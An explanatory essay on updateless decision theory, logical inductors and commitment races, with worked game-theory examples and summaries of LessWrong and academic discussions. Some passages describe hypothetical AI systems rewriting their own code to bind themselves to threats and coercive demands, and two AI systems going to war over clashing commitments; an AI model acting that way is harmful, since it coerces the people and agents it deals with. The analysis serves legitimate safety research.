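It is also unclear what Omega is predicting. One commenter on the post proposed a program that computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs this program to see whether it pays, the program wins either way. When the digit is odd, it pays in the test and collects $10,000, and when the digit is even, it keeps its $100. To prevent this, Omega has to find out what the program would do if it computed "even" when the true answer is "odd". If the program doesn't check the digit, Omega could lie to it. If the program does check, another commenter suggested looking for the shortest proof that starts from the false assumption and reaches a conclusion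 about what the program does. That rule gives strange results if the digit is very easy to compute. A coin avoids this difficulty because Omega can run the program on the input "tails" without contradicting anything.

An agent that ignored the digit in every situation would waste its computing power. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposes that an agent should pay in the pi version of the mugging but calculate the digit when offered a straight bet on it. Suppose the bet is $10 at even odds, on whichever side the agent likes. The agent would win $10 by calculating the digit first, compared with nothing on average by betting blindly.

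The workshop's participants considered an agent that gives weight both to arithmetic with the added assumption that the digit is even and to arithmetic with the assumption that it is odd, although one of the two is contradictory. In its simplest form, this agent bet on the digit without calculating it. The participants corrected this with Dai's idea of having the agent choose a program to run next instead of an answer to give. An agent whose beliefs are still evenly split rates the program "calculate the digit, then bet accordingly" highest. So a logically updateless agent may know the digit and use it to bet, but it doesn't use the digit to change the weights by which it compared the programs.

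### Thinking briefly, then choosing a policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this into a more precise procedure using a logical inductor, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computing time. Demski and colleagues explain it by comparison with a standard test of rational belief, which asks whether a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on. The test assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, but in mathematics a bookmaker who has calculated further can always win. A logical inductor meets a weaker standard, under which no bookmaker can easily take its money. How easy a betting strategy is depends on the length of its description and how much computation it needs.

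The inductor works like a market in which each statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell statements, while a theorem prover gradually settles which ones are true. Suppose the market kept selling "this digit is even" for 0.2, for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader that bought every time would win about half its bets and make a steady profit. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can keep doing this. The price therefore has to approach 1/2, and it stays there until the inductor has had time to compute the digit.

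An agent that can afford *n* steps of this process then chooses as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*). One possible choice is the logarithm of *n*, which for a million steps is about 20 in base 2.
2. It lists some policies. Each is a program that takes in all the inductor's beliefs after the full *n* steps and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility by the early beliefs. On rare occasions it picks one at random instead, so that it finds out what the others lead to.
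4. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy and takes the action that comes out.

In symbols, the third step, leaving aside the random choices, is

$$\text{best}_n=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,\Pi_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\,U(x)\;\big|\;f(x)=m,\ \text{policy}(x)=p\,\big],\qquad m=f(n)$$

Π<sub>*n*</sub> is the list of policies, and 𝔼<sub>*m*</sub> is the expected value under the inductor's beliefs after *m* steps. The number *n* also labels the decision problem. After only *m* steps, the inductor may not have prices for statements that mention a number as large as *n*, so the formula uses an unspecified *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *m*.

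One of the available policies may be to decide by the later beliefs, as an updating agent would, so the agent can choose to update wherever its early beliefs favour doing so. They don't favour it in the pi version of the mugging when the digit is too hard to compute in *f*(*n*) steps, and for large enough *n* the agent settles on a policy of paying. It refuses if the digit is easy enough to compute in that time. A designer can make it pay for easier digits too by making *f* grow more slowly, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies of any kind.

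### An agent that can simulate its predictor

A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on *f*. The agent and the predictor run the same logical inductor, but the agent runs it for *n* steps and the predictor for only *g*(*n*), which is fewer. The predictor fills the opaque box if by then it is confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the box before choosing.

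With policy selection, the result depends on how far the agent has thought when it chooses its policy:

| Early thinking, *f*(*n*) | State of the agent's early beliefs | Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too little | Still arbitrary | Could be either; suppose both boxes | $1,000 |
| Enough to be sensible, but much less than the predictor's | Expects the prediction to match its policy, but doesn't know the prediction | One box | $1,000,000 |
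| As much as the predictor's, or more | Already includes the prediction | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the bottom row, the agent knows whether the opaque box is full when it compares policies, so it takes both boxes, as a causal agent would. The predictor can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. In the middle row, the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent has chosen. The agent's early beliefs reflect this, so the agent chooses to take only the opaque box, and the predictor fills it.

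The top row shows the problem with starting too early. An inductor that has run for only a few steps might assign probability 0.9 to the box being full if the agent takes both boxes, and 0.5 if it takes one. The expected value is then $901,000 for taking both and $500,000 for taking one. The agent wrongly adopts the policy of taking both, the predictor foresees this, and later thinking can't help unless the policy itself uses that thinking.

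The post proves results about what the agent converges to as *n* grows, but not about where the good range lies for any particular *n*. abramdemski admits that the method is "just a dirty trick" and gives no guidance on choosing *f*.

Policy selection also appears to fail in one case for any *f* that keeps growing. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if it crosses while choosing its policy at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only when choosing at random, so crossing really would lead to 0. The agent can therefore prove that *if* there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, anyone who can prove a statement of that form can also prove its conclusion. So the agent proves that crossing leads to 0 and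 stays put. The post offers this only as a sketch, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

### Revising the starting point

An agent that has thought for a few moments may also have failed to imagine some possibilities, so its prior gives them no probability. Macé and colleagues examine this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash.

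A normal opponent dares if he predicts that Alice will swerve in response, and swerves if he predicts that she will dare whatever he does. If Alice is sure her opponent is normal, her best policy is always to dare, which earns her 0. But some opponents might be "crazy" and dare regardless. If the prior probability of meeting one is *p*, always daring is worth −10*p*. Swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent dare against that policy. That policy is better if *p* is above 1/10.

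Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents, adopts the policy of always daring, and then sees her opponent dare, which is impossible under her prior. She then realises that some opponents might be crazy. If she is *closed-mindedly updateless*, she keeps to her plan and risks the crash. If she is *open-mindedly updateless*, she asks what probability she would have given to crazy opponents at time 0, had she thought of them, and adopts the policy that is best under this revised prior and consistent with her past actions. If her answer is 1/5, daring is worth −2 and she swerves. If it is 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and she carries on.

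She has not updated on seeing her opponent dare. Seeing it only made her aware of a possibility, and she re-evaluates her whole policy as if she had always known of that possibility. This leaves open how she should arrive at the 1/5. A popular proposal in philosophy is that discovering a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged, but critics object that the discovery may be evidence about the old ones.

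Being open-minded makes Alice exploitable. A normal opponent who foresees her reaction can dare in order to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Alice could protect herself by being open-minded only when this can't be used against her. In this game she would then always dare, even though by her revised prior daring is worth −2 and swerving −1. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't, in general, both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy. This seems right if the revised prior is better than the old one, but it lets opponents gain by choosing what to bring to Alice's attention.

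In that proposal, the agent revises its prior when it thinks of something new. In a more radical version, ordinary evidence also gradually changes the prior. Suppose Omega asks for another $100 every week because of the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent keeps paying. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known for almost two years does not exist.

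One way to stop this is to require *eventual learning*. At time *t*, the agent judges policies by what its prior would have become after its first *f*(*t*) observations, where *f* grows without limit but possibly very slowly. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and later stops. A different requirement is that, for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by the prior updated on its first *n* observations. With *n* = 0, this means the decisions must eventually be best by the original prior too. No behaviour can satisfy this in Omega's weekly game, because paying is best by the original prior and refusing is best by the updated one. The requirement therefore restricts which priors an agent may have, and it is not known whether any prior broad enough to be useful would meet it.

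The case for eventual learning is that nobody who gives an agent a prior can be sure the prior is right. But eventual learning makes the agent dynamically inconsistent again. Before the toss, it would want to bind itself to keep paying, and it might do so if it could rewrite its own program.

### When an agent keeps its own rule

*Understanding Trust* investigates when an updateless agent would not want to rewrite itself. Its three main theorems, which Demski and colleagues describe as mathematical sketches, each concern an agent with some self-modifying actions, meaning actions that force it to respond in a given way to some later observation. Every such action has a double that looks the same from outside but does not change the agent.

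The theorem for UDT1.1 needs one assumption, *policy fairness*: two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour once all self-modifications have taken effect. Under this assumption, UDT1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy, because for every such policy there is another that behaves identically without self-modification and is therefore just as good. But a UDT1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. A real agent does, because it can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

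UDT1 chooses one action at a time, which makes it a more realistic case. The second theorem adds an assumption of *policy coordination*: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions, taken singly, to be at least as good as the action it actually takes on the same observation. This excludes the coordination failures that led Dai to replace UDT1. Under both assumptions, UDT1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The paper calls this result unsatisfying too, because the theorem more or less assumes that the agent approves of its own decisions.

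The third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT1 from five different assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one observation, which can't be the one the agent is responding to at the time, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modifying action has the same expected utility as its harmless double, given that the agent would have made the forced response anyway.
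- **Faith in joint argmax.** Take the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects to do at least as well if it is told only that its second response will be the one from the best pair as it would if it were told what that response is.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, chosen alone, is also the best when chosen together with the best non-self-modifying response to another.
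- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will always act as UDT1 prescribes, though it need not know which actions that will involve.

This result comes closer to trust in the everyday sense, since the agent relies on decisions it can't yet predict. But the third assumption is very demanding. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. All three theorems also use a single fixed prior to evaluate every action. They give an agent some reason to keep its starting point once it has one, but they don't help it choose one or cover an agent that revises its prior in the open-minded way.

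Extending the theorems to an agent that is uncertain about mathematics is harder still. The early beliefs of a logical inductor "can be almost anything", as Demski and colleagues put it, so a policy that looks best by them may not be a good one. To compare policies, the inductor would also have to assign probabilities to its possible observations, each of which is the full list of its beliefs after further thought. It can't do this directly, because at any moment it assigns probabilities to only a finite number of statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of them. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this problem of size, but as of March 2025 Demski and colleagues could only conjecture that an updateless rule and a theorem about self-trust would follow.

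### What an ignored fact costs

An agent faces the same kind of choice with every fact it might ignore as it does with the digit of pi. If it ignores the fact, it can benefit from predictors who reward it for keeping to its plan, but it can't use the fact to correct the plan, even if the plan was a mistake.

In a comment on his own post, Abram Demski wrote that an agent that ignores too much may hand control of itself to beings that we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which the agent thinks even more briefly about how to use its brief thinking. Another commenter, Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, agreed that this can help in particular cases, because it further protects the agent from learning something too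 soon. But it also gives more influence to the earliest and least sensible beliefs. Soto argued that no procedure can avoid this tradeoff in general. To know exactly which facts to ignore, an agent would need either to have thought about them already, in which case it is too late to ignore them, or to have started with the right prior by luck.

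## How commitment races arise, and why updateless agents are exposed to them

An agent that deals with others must also decide whether to ignore facts about them, such as a commitment one of them has already made. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to share a flat that neither can afford alone, and Bob signs a binding agreement to take the larger bedroom or not move in. If Alice takes this into account, she gives him the room. She would have done better to sign such an agreement herself before hearing about his. But if each signs before hearing from the other, neither moves in.

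In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so all of them commit too early.

### Bullies and cowards

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo stated the problem in general form in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). His argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it plans around a robber's demand much as it plans around bad weather.

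Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards, because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them. In everyday life, concern for their reputation usually keeps them from giving in. For example, a child who cares only about consequences will refuse to hand over his lunch money if doing so would bring more demands tomorrow. But he has no such reason to refuse if the stakes are high enough or nobody else will hear about it.

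When agents like this meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Someone who can credibly threaten serious harm can extract concessions, unless the victim has already committed not to give in. If two agents are dividing a pie, the first to commit to taking most of it leaves the other to choose between a small slice and nothing.

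Dealing with the same agent repeatedly doesn't necessarily help. The folk theorem, a result about repeated games, shows that a wide range of arrangements can last if each player expects to be punished for departing from them. The first player to make its threat of punishment credible may be able to pick the arrangement that suits it best.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in 1984. He imagined people who cannot deceive one another and never knowingly act against their own interests. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out his threats, and letting everyone know. The others could protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who never give in. In Parfit's story, a man on a desert island enslaves his only companion by threatening to blow them both up. The companion frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. Then the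 man forgets this for a moment and makes his usual threat to get a coconut. The companion refuses, so the man carries out the threat and both die.

Parfit thought it was rational for the companion to become a threat-ignorer, but irrational for him to ignore that threat. An updateless agent would reject the second claim. If ignoring threats was the best policy according to its prior, it would ignore this one and keep the coconut.

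### What "first" means

In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose one driver throws out his steering wheel at noon, and the other throws out hers a minute later without having looked. They crash, because his earlier commitment had no influence on hers. If she instead predicts at eleven that he will throw out his wheel at noon, she plans to swerve, and he has won before he acts.

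So an agent can be first without moving quickly, as long as others find out what it will do before they commit themselves. This can put a better-informed agent at a disadvantage. When a commenter suggested that commitment races favour whoever knows and understands more, Kokotajlo answered that an ignorant agent might commit to war unless it gets its way. A cowardly agent that knows enough to predict this will give in.

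### Many commitments at once

Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". An agent that becomes updateless adopts a policy covering every observation it might make, including every threat or demand it might receive, whereas the student who gave away his shoes committed himself to one thing for one evening.

An agent that expects to meet others who can predict it therefore has a reason to become updateless early. Suppose Bob commits on Tuesday to taking 80 per cent of a pie or destroying it. Alice refuses if she became updateless on Monday, when she thought Bob would probably back down if she refused such demands. If she waits until Wednesday and has heard about his commitment, her starting beliefs include it, and the best policy by those beliefs is to accept 20 per cent. In a comment on his post, Kokotajlo explained that an updateless agent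 gives in to the demands it already believed in when it became updateless, but will make demands of anyone it then expected to give in.

Waiting also helps, because an agent that thinks for longer is less likely to adopt a foolish policy. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, all agents would benefit from learning more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest.

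This is his answer to people who say that intelligent agents would surely foresee the disaster and make better commitments. They might if they took the time, but the race gives them a reason not to. When he first heard of updatelessness, for example, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way of binding himself to it. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Fortunately, she could not make the threat binding.

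Kokotajlo was mainly worried about advanced AI. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he doubted that this is much evidence about AI systems, which might be able to commit themselves simply by changing their own code. Their threats may also be easier to believe and harder to retaliate against. He did not claim that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome, and he described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

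### A calculation with Chicken

A small example shows how two updateless agents can get into a crash that both wanted to avoid. In this version of Chicken, the payoffs to each driver are:

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Dare | 1 | −10 |

Alice thinks that Bob is one of two types. With probability *q* he is a reader, who learns her policy before choosing and makes the best response to it. Otherwise he is a blind committer, who has bound himself to dare without finding out anything about her. She considers two policies:

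- **Always dare.** A reader sees that he can only swerve or crash, so he swerves and Alice gets 1. A blind committer dares and she gets −10. The expected value is *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10.
- **Yield to any commitment.** A reader sees that Alice will swerve if he commits to daring, so he commits. A blind committer has committed already. Alice gets −1 either way.

Always daring is better than yielding if 11*q* − 10 is greater than −1, which requires *q* to be above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If Alice's prior puts *q* at 0.95, always daring is worth 0.45 to her and yielding is worth −1, so she adopts the policy of always daring.

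Bob has the same prior about Alice, does the same calculation and adopts the same policy. They crash, and each gets −10.

Both agents calculated correctly from a prior that gave the other a 95 per cent chance of being a reader, but both had committed without reading. If every agent follows the policy that is best under this prior, none of them is a reader, so the prior is wrong about them. It might still be accurate for a population consisting mostly of readers.

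An agent that updates would swerve and avoid the crash if it saw in time that the other driver had committed. An updateless agent with this policy would see the same thing and drive on. It would know that it was in the unlucky 5 per cent of cases, but its policy had already taken those into account.

A worse crash makes daring less attractive but doesn't remove the problem. If each agent loses 100 in a crash instead of 10, always daring is better only when *q* is above 99/101, or about 98 per cent. Two agents that are 99 per cent confident will still crash, and each will lose ten times as much.

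One commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't see it, so a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. With the payoffs above, two drivers who can't learn anything about each other's choice have an equilibrium in which each dares one time in ten. They crash only once in a hundred games, and each gets −0.1 on average. But Kokotajlo pointed out that wearing a blindfold is a kind of commitment too, because the driver can no longer respond to what the other does. If Alice puts hers on and then dares because she expects Bob to be watching, she is the blind committer in the calculation.

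### Agents that only want to be fair

Agents can also get into a disastrous conflict when neither is trying to take advantage of the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about commitment races for a while and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into a war.

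The two ideas he mentions are standard solutions to bargaining problems. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any agreement. The two solutions are the same in many simple cases, such as splitting a sum of money between two people who value it equally.

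They disagree in the following example. Alice and Bob both get 0 if they don't reach an agreement. Bob can get as much as 1 while Alice gets anything up to 1/2. Above 1/2, each gain for Alice lowers the most Bob can get by twice as much, until she has 1 and he has 0. The possible outcomes, with Alice's utility first, are the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (1, 0) and everything between them.

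| Solution | Alice | Bob | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1 | The product of the gains is 1/2, the highest possible |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 2/3 | Each gets two-thirds of a possible maximum of 1 |

Suppose Alice thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fair and Bob thinks the Nash solution is. Alice asks for 2/3, but Bob thinks she is entitled to only 1/2. Bob asks for 1, but Alice thinks he is entitled to only 2/3. Each sees the other as a bully and carries out the punishment, although both would have preferred either solution to a fight.

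They would have had no conflict if each had adopted the other's standard. Alice would then have asked for 1/2 and Bob for 2/3, which leaves something to spare. They clash because each has the standard that favours itself, as we would expect if agents choose their standards partly for their own gain.

Insisting on a standard is much like daring in Chicken. If a fight leaves both with 0, Alice expects to gain by insisting on 2/3 instead of accepting 1/2 when she thinks Bob is more than 3/4 likely to go along with her. Bob expects to gain by insisting on 1 instead of accepting 2/3 when he thinks Alice is more than 2/3 likely to go along with him. If each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to go along, both insist and both get nothing.

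### Moving the problem into the prior

In February 2024, Soto argued against those who expect very capable agents to avoid such conflicts by being updateless. Whether an updateless agent crashes depends on its prior beliefs about other agents. In the Chicken example, two agents with *q* = 0.5 yield to commitments, while two with *q* = 0.95 crash. The updateless rule specifies how to choose a policy given *q*, but not what *q* should be.

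Neither agent can safely find out what the other has done before choosing. If Alice lets her action depend on what Bob has done, Bob has some control over her action and can use it. She may lose this way even if she never observes him, because thinking about what he is likely to do roughly simulates him. Thinking about the incentives in Chicken, for example, might convince her that he has probably committed to daring. An agent that fears this may stop thinking and commit based on the vague opinions it already has.

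Soto's earlier point about ignoring facts applies here too. If Alice decides which facts to use only after learning everything she can, it is too late, because another agent can exploit a decision that depends on what she has learned. In his view, functional decision theory doesn't help either, because an agent following it also needs beliefs about how its choice affects others, and given those beliefs, committing without further thought may look like the best choice.

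*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists among its unsolved problems that the commitment race "extends into logical time". Logical time orders agents by what they have worked out rather than by clock time. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) introduced the term to LessWrong readers. An agent that thinks briefly and then commits is early in logical time, because an agent that thinks for longer can calculate what it did. The agent that thinks longer then faces a commitment it knows about, like a driver in a game of Chicken who has seen the other driver throw out the steering wheel.

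This means ignoring observations isn't enough to keep an agent out of the race. The agent would also need the logical updatelessness discussed earlier, and Dai adds that it isn't clear how to make its most obvious version work. The agent's very early beliefs may include a *q* of 0.95 for no good reason.

Soto also considers whether agents that race would survive for long. An agent that always dares with *q* at 0.95 usually wins 1 and occasionally loses 10. If a crash permanently disables an agent, this one has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 such games, even if its prior is accurate. Agents that update might outlast it, much as gamblers who stake only part of their money tend to outlast those who stake everything. But an agent that always yields loses 1 every time and may eventually have nothing left. Soto doesn't think it is clear which kind would do better.

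### Why an updateless agent might not race

In a reply to Soto, Yudkowsky rejected this description of updateless agents. He wrote that being updateless protects an agent from being harmed by information, rather than making it afraid of information. An agent has a reason to avoid information only if it would react badly to it, and an updateless agent can read a threat carefully and still ignore it if that is the best policy.

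Soto agreed that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information. But it must decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns, and he thinks this decision creates the race. Two agents with different priors may decide differently and find out too late that their policies clash.

Another commenter doubted that updateless agents could race. The commenter argued that such an agent takes time to calculate its decision, but the calculation only reveals what it was always going to do, so neither agent really decides first. Soto answered that the agents don't know the result while they are calculating. If Alice believes that her daring makes Bob more likely to swerve, perhaps because he is simulating her, she has a reason to settle on daring before thinking about him any further. She would have no reason to hurry if she believed his choice had nothing to do with hers.

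Yudkowsky also argues, in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, that races occur only among agents that respond foolishly to commitments. He uses the ultimatum game, in which two players can divide a sum of money but get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose the sum is $10, he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other player has committed to demanding $6. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. If the demand were $9, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/9. Either demand is therefore worth slightly less than $5 on average to the other player, and committing to it earlier wouldn't make it worth any more.

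The same approach works in Chicken. Suppose Alice normally swerves, but swerves slightly less than ten times in eleven against someone who has committed to daring. Daring is then worth slightly less than 10/11 − 10/11 = 0 to Bob, and he gets 0 if both swerve. If he is a reader, he swerves. If both follow Alice's policy, both swerve and neither loses anything.

However, an updateless agent with *q* at 0.95 wouldn't choose this policy. It is worth 0 against a reader and about −1.82 against a blind committer, or −0.09 on average, while always daring is worth 0.45. Alice's prior is that most people can be bullied, so under the updateless rule she bullies them. Refusing to be bullied discourages others only if they expect it. Kokotajlo similarly argued, as a reason for optimism, that an agent has much less reason to commit to aggressive demands if it expects to meet many others with defences against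 exploitation, since such demands will mostly lead to fights.

A commenter also objected that Yudkowsky's approach assumes the other player will respond to the incentives he sets, when she may be trying to set incentives for him. She could commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from hers, in proportion to the difference. Yudkowsky then has a reason to adopt her idea of fairness, just as she has a reason to adopt his. He denied that sufficiently intelligent agents would compete in this way to be the more sophisticated one, and said he would refuse to reward an opponent who tried. His critics asked why anyone should expect most intelligent agents to share that attitude.

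Soto doubts that agents will solve the problem just by being very intelligent, because it gets harder as they get cleverer. As a Go program improves, it finds it easier to beat a human but not to beat a copy of itself. Better reasoners can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), is more hopeful. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

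### Telling the two types apart

The case against racing is strongest if Alice can tell which type of opponent she is facing. She can then dare against readers and swerve for blind committers. A reader who was hoping to make her surrender sees that she won't, so he swerves. The three policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Against a reader | Against a blind committer | Expected value | Value when *q* = 0.95 |
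|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 1 | −10 | 11*q* − 10 | 0.45 |
| Yield to any commitment | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare against readers, swerve for blind committers | 1 | −1 | 2*q* − 1 | 0.90 |

The last policy is at least as good as the others whatever *q* is. It requires Alice to look at her opponent before driving, so the information is worth up to 0.45 to her. In this case, Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent has no reason to stay ignorant. Learning that a reader has tried to commit doesn't make Alice yield, because her policy is already not to yield in that situation.

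In practice, she may not be able to tell. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, originally argued that agents don't need to hurry, because they can refuse to simulate one another until they have thought carefully and committed. Four days later, its author reported a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who committed *without foreseeing that it would yield*. The exception seems to have no downside, because the agents it applies to didn't foresee it and so can't have been encouraged by it. But if enough agents add it, committing blindly becomes advantageous after all, at least for an agent that doesn't know this.

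A commenter on the post replied that refusing a committed agent can punish the earlier decision to commit. Suppose someone chooses to become something like a rock with a demand written on it. The rock can't respond to incentives, but the person could when he made that choice. If such people hide where their rocks came from, others will start to suspect all rocks and refuse them too, and the strategy will stop working.

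The reply is a good one, but if Alice can't tell a disguised reader from a blind committer, she has to treat them the same way, and she must again choose between always daring and always yielding. Compared with yielding, daring gains her 2 for every disguised reader it deters, because she gets 1 instead of −1, and loses her 9 for every genuine blind committer. Daring is therefore better only if disguised readers outnumber genuine blind committers by more than 4.5 to 1, which is the same condition as before, that *q* is above 9/11.

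Even if Alice can perfectly recognize blind committers and readers, that doesn't settle what happens when Bob uses the same policy as she does, because he fits neither type. Unlike a blind committer, he looks at her before choosing, and unlike the readers described so far, he won't swerve just because she is going to dare. If each mistakes the other for a reader, both dare and both get −10.

Alice and Bob can do better if they recognise that they are running the same policy and have the same prior. Much like Dai's two copies, they can then compare the outcome if agents like them all swerve for one another, which gives each of them 0, with the outcome if they all dare. But suppose Alice recognises Bob as an agent like herself, while Bob's prior makes him think that she is a reader who will back down. She swerves and he dares, so she gets −1. If her prior had led her to expect this, she might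 have chosen to dare against agents like him, and they would have crashed.

Dai has been thinking about the problem since 2009 and doubts that it has a good solution even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about particular games into a general decision rule. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't know how either. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have.

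## Ways to avoid a commitment race

Nobody has found a general decision rule that keeps updateless agents out of commitment races, but several proposals might make races rarer or less destructive. Agents could make their commitments depend on one another's, refuse unfair demands only some of the time, agree on a less harmful way to fight, or wait before making a commitment binding. The usefulness of each remedy depends on whether the agents must have the same beliefs, whether they must adopt it before the race starts, and what happens if only one agent adopts it.

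### Commitments that depend on each other

The terms of Bob's agreement about the larger bedroom didn't depend on anything Alice had signed, but they could have. Game theorists study commitments that depend on each other through program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this definition in 2004.

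The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. In the program game, Alice can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, both get 3. If he submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch.

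This program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have since designed more robust ones. One type looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Another usually simulates its opponent and responds to the simulated move, but occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

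Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, and Kalai and co-authors proved a similar result for conditional commitments in 2010. According to the summary in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), such theorems show that any payoffs the players could reach together can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

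That leaves many equilibria. In the earlier version of Chicken, a driver can guarantee −1 by swerving, so it is an equilibrium outcome for Alice to dare while Bob swerves, for Bob to dare while Alice swerves, or for both to swerve. If the programs can share a random number, they can also swerve together nine times in ten and crash once in ten, and always dare against anyone who submits a different program. Each driver then gets −1 on average, and neither can do better by switching programs. The prisoner's dilemma has bad equilibria too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium there.

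In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would at least rather be in the cooperative equilibrium than in the bad one. In Chicken each wants a different equilibrium, and each may submit a program that insists on its own favourite. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The meeting takes place only if the assistants choose the same slot:

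| Slot both choose | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob's program chooses slot 1 if hers is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise, and a 20 per cent chance that it is "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 1" is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to her, while always choosing slot 2 is worth 1, so she submits "always slot 1". Bob has the matching belief about her and submits "always slot 2". Neither program uses its access to the other's code, and Alice and Bob never meet.

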